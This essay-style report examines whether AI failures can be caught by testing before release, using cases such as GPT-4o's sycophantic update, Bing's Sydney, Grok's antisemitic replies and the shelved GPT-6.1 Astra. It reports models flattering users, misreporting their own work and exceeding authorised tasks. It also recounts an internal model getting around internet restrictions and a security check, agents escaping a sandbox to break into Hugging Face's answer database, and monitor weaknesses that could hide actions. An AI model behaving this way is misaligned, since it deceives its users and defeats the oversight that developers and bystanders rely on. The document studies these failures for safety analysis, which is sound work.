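Four questions help to sort such cases. Did anyone know of this kind of failure before the release? Could an existing test have found it? Did the developer run that test? Did it act on the result? A failure that the public discovers supports the argument for early release only if no reasonable test would have found it first, though supporters of early release tend to count every such failure. If the developer skipped the test or released the model despite the result, the case is mainly evidence about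 how the company makes decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Sam Altman admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as quoted in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025).

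OpenAI builds such an update from many small changes, which its staff test separately and then combine. The reinforcement learning stage combines several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

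OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose the main signal prefers a candid answer to a flattering one by 1 point, while user ratings prefer the flattering answer by 3. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favours candour only while

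*1 − w > 3w, or w < ¼*

The candid answer wins at a weight of 20%, but the flattering one wins once the weight reaches 30%. OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment. It also thought memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Experiments that vary only the reward test the explanation better than one company's reconstruction does.

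Combining three changes does little to excuse OpenAI for missing the problem, because it reviewed them together, in the version that was going to users. Fixed "offline" evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff who knew the company's rules for model behaviour also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

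Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on good test results over this vague unease, and later said that was the wrong call. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary named after OpenAI's article, Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was overruling the people who had talked to the model on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

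OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for sycophancy in December 2022, which gave a model a short biography of a user and checked whether its opinions shifted to match. Tests from October 2023 checked whether an assistant praised an argument more highly when the user claimed to like it, and whether it gave up a correct answer when the user expressed doubt. The same research found that people sometimes preferred a sycophantic answer to a correct one, a direct warning about rewards based on ratings.

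It is less certain that those published tests would have caught this update, because a model whose political answers stay steady can still praise a terrible business plan. But a more suitable test would have taken little effort. If the updated model endorsed only 5% of a set of plainly bad plans, 60 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one endorsement, and running the old version on the same prompts would show whether the new one was worse.

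### Why the A/B test gave the wrong answer

The A/B test was itself a small deployment, but its results were still misleading. OpenAI looked at aggregate measures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Testing a model on a random sample of users can show how often it misbehaves only if someone measures misbehaviour.

Suppose users approve of 60% of the answers they rate from the new model and 55% from the old, and one rated answer in 1,000 from the new model encourages something dangerous. Even if users gave every dangerous answer a thumbs-down, this would take at most 0.1 percentage points off the new model's 5-point lead. A larger A/B test would have estimated the lead more precisely without making the danger easier to see. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on user ratings, so the test partly repeated the mistake it was supposed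 to detect.

This counts against the view that limited use is enough. OpenAI afterwards proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would comment directly before some launches. That suits the problem better, because users can report that the model agrees with everything. But volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and people who enjoy flattery may not report it.

Wide release did reveal the failure quickly. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it realized something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could make the repair quickly because it controlled the servers, but by then the update had gone to all of ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's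 first and shorter explanation. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI also learned that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company said it had not seen as much even a year earlier. In the misbehaviour formula, this raised the share of conversations in which flattery could do serious harm. A sycophancy test would not have revealed the change, and records of use were the natural place to find it.

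ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) gives a harsher version of events. It summarizes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and claims that the company knew about the sycophancy and kept it because it brought people back. This is close to OpenAI's own account of the launch, in which approval from users outweighed a warning from staff. The claim does not fit well with the update's withdrawal four days later, but it may fit the longer period better, because a company can withdraw one update and still care how often people return.

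### Long conversations, in Bing and in ChatGPT

Microsoft had a related problem two years earlier. On 7 February 2023 it began offering people on a waiting list a new version of its search engine, Bing, which included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened several users. In a conversation of about two hours, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft wrote on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into answering in a tone its designers didn't intend. In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71% of the ratings for Bing's AI answers had been thumbs-up. Two days later it limited each session to five exchanges.

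Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. That is hard to accept, because one man produced this failure in an evening. A tester could have done the same if someone had thought of using a search engine for company. Microsoft said it had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for social entertainment. This is the better argument for release, because it concerns what people choose to do.

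Microsoft also had a warning from limited use. It had tested an earlier chatbot called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on the company's support forum about its rude replies. The earlier version used different models, so the complaint doesn't prove that Microsoft knew what the new one would do. Still, the case shows that a small trial can reveal signs of a problem, though they help little unless they reach someone who can delay a launch.

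After February 2023, AI developers had reason to test long conversations separately from short ones. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training could weaken. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages. On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide on 11 April, sued the company. The flattering update came two weeks after his death, and he had used earlier versions of ChatGPT, so news reports that treat the two episodes as one are misleading about the cause.

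According to its account of the April update, OpenAI checked models' answers to questions about suicide and health before launch. But passing a short test is weak evidence that a safeguard will hold through a conversation that lasts for weeks. If a safeguard fails on one message in 1,000, independently each time, a single question will almost never expose the problem, but the chance of at least one failure over 500 messages is 39%. If the safeguard also weakens during the conversation, the chance is higher, and one-message tests cannot measure how much higher.

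The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. These cases are reason enough to investigate, but we can't tell from them how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some people in crisis will use any service that has hundreds of millions of users, and reporters hear about only some of the cases.

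Once OpenAI had named the problem, it could work on it in the laboratory. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models kept to the desired behaviour more than 95% of the time in difficult long conversations, which it had based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included mental health tests in which a simulated user puts the model under pressure over a whole conversation. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards.) *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an October update, listed a further test, MentalHealthBench. Simulated users were technically possible well before 2025, but real use seems to have provided the reason to build them.

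### Grok's new instructions

A change to the code around a model can also cause a failure, even if the model itself stays the same. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in replies to users. xAI apologised and explained that a change to the code around the model had been live for 16 hours. The instructions this code passed to Grok included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct and reflecting the tone of the post it was answering. The second instruction led Grok to reflect extremist posts, of which X had many.

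xAI found the cause by running the model with different lines of the instructions removed and watching what changed. The company could have done the same experiment a day earlier, using posts that were already on X. Nor was the general risk new. In May 2025 Grok had brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised stricter review of such changes. Nothing that xAI published about the July episode describes a test of the new instructions on replies to hostile posts.

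This case gives the least support of any here to the idea that only release reveals failures. It does show that testing the model alone in the laboratory is not enough. A developer has to test the model together with its instructions and tools, and test again after changing any of them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, and other failures caught in time

A similar conflict between useful and safe behaviour led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned October release in ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports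 that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

All four questions have favourable answers here. OpenAI knew about both kinds of failure. The card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, lists tests of whether it obeyed restrictions, respected warnings and deceived users about its programming work, so the company had ways to look for such faults and an older model to compare with the new one. It tested the new model and cancelled the launch because of the results. In spring 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had said it used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch directly. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to let such concerns stop a release even when A/B tests looked good. Cancelling the launch is consistent with that promise, although a series of incidents in 2026 had given OpenAI other reasons for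 caution.

GPT-6.1's failures were closely tied to its greater persistence with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Users see the finished task and the model's account of how it did the work, which could be false, so an A/B test of satisfaction might well have favoured this model, as it had favoured the flattering GPT-4o. This is a guess, since no such test of GPT-6.1 is on record, but it is a good reason not to treat approval in limited use as a substitute for an audit of the model's actions.

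Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Compared with an October launch, the cancellation delayed the release by about two and a half to seven weeks, which is substantial for a company in a close race with Anthropic but much shorter than an indefinite halt.

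The replacement, GPT-6.2, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, according to an OpenAI summary quoted by Mowshowitz. This resembles one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, though the company may have found it milder in GPT-6.2, which it released while disclosing the result. OpenAI had also seen resistance to jailbreaks fall during development, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A test result can therefore lead to a cancelled release, a repair or only a line in a system card, and readers can't tell from that line how bad a result would have stopped the launch.

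Earlier system cards describe other failures found in testing. While testing GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, OpenAI found that in rare cases the model began imitating the user's voice. The company restricted the model to approved voices and added a second program to detect any other voice. Few people would have predicted that failure, so it counts against the view that laboratories find only what they expect. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic had also found that early versions obeyed harmful system prompts, partly because it had accidentally left a set of examples out of the training data. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it.

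Release decisions based on a model's dangerous abilities should be counted separately from those based on alignment failures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because of its skill in cyber operations. A model can be excellent at breaking into computers and do so only when authorised, so the delay is not evidence that alignment tests work.

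### Where the process broke down

| Case | Kind of failure known? | Could an existing test have found it? | Did the developer run it? | Did it act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Partly, from a complaint in India | Yes, a long conversation with a tester | No sign of an adequate one | No sign that the complaint delayed the launch |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes | Probably, or a cheap variant | No, but testers felt unease | No, good ratings prevailed |
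| Grok, July 2025 | Yes, after the episode in May | Yes, replies to old posts | No sign of it | No result to act on |
| ChatGPT in long conversations, 2025 | Yes in outline, after Bing | Only in part, since short tests missed it | Short tests, yes | The short tests gave too little warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, OpenAI cancelled the release |

It is not clear that any of the four failures that reached the public could only have been found through public use. This supports the view that a suitable test usually exists or would be easy to build, and that developers skip it or overrule it. The failure in long conversations is the strongest evidence that public use is needed, because testers had to learn how people were using ChatGPT before they could imitate it well. GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator was more of a surprise, but an audit of simulated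 conversations would have caught it too.

But these answers depend on hindsight. Once a failure is famous, the test that would have caught it seems obvious, and an old forum post that nobody followed up seems like a clear warning. At the time, the developers had hundreds of other possible failures to consider. Sycophancy was still foreseeable, because OpenAI's own rules named it and published tests for it existed. A search engine's declaration of love was harder to foresee. A fair judgment would consider all the tests that a careful developer had the resources to run before release, but nobody listed them in advance for any of these products.

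Tests also draw heavily on earlier failures. OpenAI says that it often creates a fixed evaluation after identifying a failure, and it added sycophancy tests to its launch process only after the rollback. A test that catches a problem in 2026 may therefore exist because users or the company's own staff ran into that problem before. Earlier failures partly explain the GPT-6.1 Astra catch, but case reports rarely state how much such failures contributed.

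### What cases leave out

Counts of known failures and known catches are a poor measure of how well laboratories work, because the two become public at different rates. Suppose 100 models each have a serious fault, and laboratories catch 90 of the faults. If developers disclose one catch in ten and all ten missed faults become public, the public record will contain nine catches and ten misses. A reader would conclude that laboratories catch fewer than half of the faults instead of 90%.

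Some evidence suggests that unreported cases of failures stopping a release are becoming more common. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report for which journalists spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public. Each of those models could be a success for laboratory testing that never gets a case report. The record of failures found after release is also incomplete, since testers and users may both miss a subtle failure.

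Case reports also lack a denominator, the number of releases in which the same failure could have occurred. GPT-4o is a rare case with a partial one. OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness between its launch in May 2024 and May 2025. If the April update was one of the five and the only one with a fault of this size, the observed rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. That interval is too wide to tell whether OpenAI's review process was poor or the failure was bad luck.

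Developers write most of these accounts and choose what to explain. OpenAI's article on sycophancy is unusually frank, and Willison compared it to a good engineering report after an outage. Even so, it attributes the launch to misread evidence, while the New York Times interviews point to the commercial value of keeping people engaged. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the internal messages and the A/B results. The coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra has fewer independent sources than it appears to, because Rai, Digital Trends and Engadget all rely on one Wall Street Journal report, much of which rests on Jain's explanation.

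Nobody can measure the harm that a cancelled release prevented, because it never happened. Models sometimes behave worse in a test than in real work, as Hsu and Arnesen found for warnings. GPT-6.1 Astra might have done less or more damage than its test results suggested. To find out how reliable such decisions are, a developer would have to record its prediction for every candidate model before deciding whether to release it, keep the records for models it holds back, and let an outsider compare the predictions for released models with what happens after release.

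## Case reports: internal use and tests that reached real systems

Internal use, the first stage of deployment after the sandbox, can show how much real work adds to earlier tests. In July 2026 OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of one case of internal use. Within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

### The long-running model

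In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and was monitoring what it did while a limited number of employees used it. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that access had been paused because the model had misbehaved in ways the company's evaluations had not caught.

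In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants are supposed to post on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, but this one spent an hour getting past them and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already read it, and six record-breaking entries in a row later cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of those entries during another company's test. Publishing the training method harmed nobody, but if the model had posted a customer's secrets, OpenAI could not have recalled those either.

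In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it found a way around the check, and said that it was doing so both to the user and in its written reasoning. Each step could look acceptable by itself, which is a problem for safeguards that approve or block one action at a time.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It added a monitor that followed whole sessions and could pause them until the user had looked at what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It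 restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

It is hard to say how much safer the model became, because OpenAI gave no counts and a model does not always repeat its actions in a replay. The severity ratings are also debatable. One incident rated "low-severity" was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

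### Would longer tests have been enough?

OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, since no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. But some of its evidence fits the view that laboratory tests can also find these problems. Its main example, the GitHub post, happened during an internal evaluation, not while an employee was using the model for practical work. OpenAI had also written its existing evaluations for models that worked for shorter periods. This model needed an hour to reach the internet, so a test that ended after 30 minutes would have recorded only an unsuccessful attempt. Testers can also discover without real users that a model forgets its instructions, by giving it an instruction at the start of a ten-hour task and checking whether it still follows it at the end.

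On this reading, OpenAI's tests were too short and too tidy, and internal use simply supplied the first long, untidy tasks.

But someone has to think of a complication before a laboratory test can include it. The speedrun went wrong because OpenAI's instructions conflicted with the contest's rules. In one of the replays, a resource the model had been using disappeared, and the model then explored machines it had no good reason to enter. Ordinary work produces such complications every day, without test writers having to invent them. OpenAI also found that when a model improved on the tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in later use. That is a good reason to build tests from incidents, but OpenAI did not compare them with tests that a careful team could have written beforehand. It could have done so by giving the original model and plenty of computing time to people who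 knew nothing of the incidents, and seeing which failures they found.

This episode supports the argument for limited use more than the argument for wide release. OpenAI found the failures through use by a small group of its own employees, without first exposing customers to the model. It could pause access because the group was small.

Learning from internal use has the disadvantage that outsiders hear about the failures late or never. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Meanwhile, the company had praised the same model's mathematics without mentioning its behaviour. An earlier warning could have helped other developers with similarly persistent models. OpenAI itself had known since about May that a model could get out of its sandbox, and in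 July several hundred of its agents did so in another test.

### Tests that reached other people's systems

The July test was meant to measure the models' skill in cyber operations. According to Transformer, OpenAI used versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models left their isolated environment and broke into a database that held the answers to the test. The database belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

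The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that breaches by its own models had affected three organisations. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which was in April. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

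The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested models with access to the live internet. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). The count does not measure how serious the actions were, and the rate would differ on other tasks.

Much of the case for laboratory testing assumes that a failure in the laboratory stays there, and these events weaken that assumption. It holds when a model only answers questions, but an agent takes actions, and a realistic test gives it something real to act on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed during a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers. Mizrahi had complained that AI companies experiment on the public without consent. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test,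 whereas users of a released chatbot have at least chosen to use it.

A single test run can be more dangerous than a single use by a customer. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and in a cyber test they ask it to attack something. Customers get a version with safeguards and mostly ask for help with ordinary tasks. But there are far more customers than test runs, and some customers are malicious, so the total risk from a release may still be much larger.

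Anthropic's breaches came from correctable mistakes in setting up the tests, but sealing the laboratory off from real systems has proved difficult even for a company that was trying hard. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 18 August OpenAI described stricter sandboxing, network isolation and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. On 20 September a model in training still got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home.

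Sealing also makes a test less realistic. A simulated internet protects bystanders, but a model may notice the simulation, and testers must build every website and service the model might look for. A live connection solves both problems but puts bystanders at risk. Looking for rare failures increases that risk because it takes many runs. A laboratory needs about 30,000 runs to be likely to see a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If models took unsanctioned actions as often as they did in the institute's tests, about 2,500 of those runs would include at least one such action. No laboratory could responsibly do this on the open internet, so laboratories must look for rare failures in simulation and keep live tests few, short and closely watched.

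### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's three-stage scheme of November 2026, with a safety review before a model moves up a stage, is partly a response to these incidents. In the research stage, where OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the surrounding software.

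Models get much more access at the internal stage. Employees can let a model use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI watches for attempts to bypass restrictions or send sensitive data where it should not go. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. IT Home reports that a "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

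This order of stages protects outsiders from untested models, but a model may first use the live internet while doing real work for an employee. The review before that step has to rely on evidence from sealed environments. If the long-running model's failures did depend on the messiness of real work, the scheme lets OpenAI discover them during internal use, where it can see them and stop the model. Somebody still has to use the model in those conditions before anyone knows how it will behave.

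In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. When a model in training can reach the internet, it is no longer plausible to treat training as harmless preparation, as most arguments about release do.

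OpenAI carries out these reviews itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. State law adds little to this oversight. When Transformer surveyed the laws in July, California's was the only state law on frontier AI safety in force in the United States. It requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months, but the reports are private and don't have to meet a minimum standard. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate. One lawyer quoted by Transformer thought the Hugging Face breach would probably not have counted as a reportable incident under the state laws.

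### Outside assessors inside the company

Outsiders had already begun to examine companies' internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for releases, which suits a risk that begins before a model is released.

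METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. Two people found all this in three weeks, which suggests that outside testing is useful. But the public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers had no right to reveal what OpenAI had removed.

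In September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued OpenAI the same week. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, an allegation no court has yet tested.

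METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It hopes to return for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how the results influence release decisions. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

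Apollo Research's task bears most directly on the dispute between laboratory tests and use. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. They will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether evaluations can elicit it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Because Apollo will examine evaluations and internal use separately, it can compare them for the same kind of failure at the same company.

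| | Apollo finds attempts in internal use | Apollo finds none in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations elicit subversion | Laboratory tests could have given a warning. | Real work may seldom create the conditions of the tests, or the monitors missed some attempts. |
| Evaluations do not elicit it | Internal use revealed a failure that the tests missed. | This is reassuring only if OpenAI could have detected such reasoning. |

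To show that a test could have found the failure first, Apollo would have to finish its evaluations before reading the records of internal use. If it designs them after reading the records and they produce the same behaviour, it will have shown only that a test can reproduce a known failure.

Apollo plans one report on training and another on the remaining three questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge, which is an improvement on the summer's terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

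### Objections to the terms

Critics say this is far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

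OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The restrictions on assessors' conversations with staff seem more damaging than the narrow scopes. Before the GPT-4o update, the best warning was a few testers' feeling that something was slightly off, which did not show up in any evaluation score. Staff who work with a new model every day are likely to mention such things to one another first, probably on Slack. An assessor who sees only selected models, flagged incidents and approved staff will have trouble finding failures that OpenAI's own systems missed, and finding those failures is the best reason to study internal use.

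Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz says the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in work with outsiders. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they followed the working norms of the time, and warn that former colleagues no longer know what is allowed. They have an interest in the dispute, but whoever is right, employees who have watched it may become more careful around assessors.

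Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations credible, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The reviews between its three stages therefore have no outside check. Anthropic has reportedly given METR employee-level access, but even that may not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading everything an employee can read would take up most of their time. Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six people. Limiting an assessment to a narrow question can therefore be reasonable, provided that the assessors choose the question and are free to follow the evidence.

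None of the four organisations appears to have published a report from the programme by early December 2026. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definite finding. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027 even if they began on the day of the announcement.

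## Studies of real conversations: what use reveals about people's needs and harms

Employees who use a model for work seldom ask it whether to leave a husband or how to live with an illness. The right answer to such questions depends partly on who is asking and why. Some researchers conclude that alignment is partly a property of the interaction between a model, its user and the setting. If they are right, nobody can know everything an aligned model should do before people use it.

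### One model in two medical services

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary medical services built on the same model. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the first service returns the model's first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Both services use identical weights, so no test of the model alone can distinguish them.

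They write this as

*B = f(M, S, C)*

where *B* is the behaviour that users meet and *M* is the model. *S* is the scaffolding around it, such as its instructions, memory, tools and screen design. *C* is the context, which includes the users, their tasks and whoever supervises the system. Someone who knows only *M* can't work out *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

This is correct, and Grok's change of instructions in July 2025 is an example. The implications for release depend on which term is unknown. A developer writes *S* for its own products and can test it beforehand, although business customers also write instructions that the developer may see only later. *C* is harder to know in advance because it includes who will use the model, their state of mind and what they want. The case for learning from use therefore rests mostly on *C*.

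Vishwarupe and colleagues then checked whether published benchmarks, the fixed tests that researchers use to compare models, measure interaction. They chose 16 and had two outside coders score each from 0 to 2 on eight properties, such as whether it tests how well a model handles unclear requests or keeps track of what the user said earlier. The coders agreed on 92% of the scores in the main part of the audit, which covered 11 of the benchmarks. None of the 16 measured whether a model helps its user check an answer, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. Four benchmarks concentrated on interaction, but they measured largely different parts of it.

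WildBench, one of the 16, draws on more than a million real conversations, but it grades single responses and scored zero on six of the eight properties. Using real data is not enough to make a benchmark a test of interaction. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because it used data from real users but measured the wrong thing.

The researchers chose both the benchmarks and the eight properties, and they acknowledge that other choices would have produced a different audit. Companies also run tests other than public benchmarks, such as OpenAI's mental health tests with simulated users.

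### An experiment on interaction without any users

In a second study, Vishwarupe and colleagues kept three models fixed and changed only their instructions. They wrote 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which left out something needed for a good answer. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, making 180 transcripts. Two coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received scored the transcripts. For the 12 incomplete questions, the table shows the average score, from 0 to 2, for how well an answer helped a user to check it.

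| Model | Plain chatbot | Told to ask questions first | Told to propose a plan first | Told to help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of verifying the answer. These instructions raised Claude's score to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, and Llama did best as a plain chatbot. Developers therefore can't assume that instructions that work on one model will work on another. Each figure is based on only 12 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Claude's increase is far too large to be due to chance.

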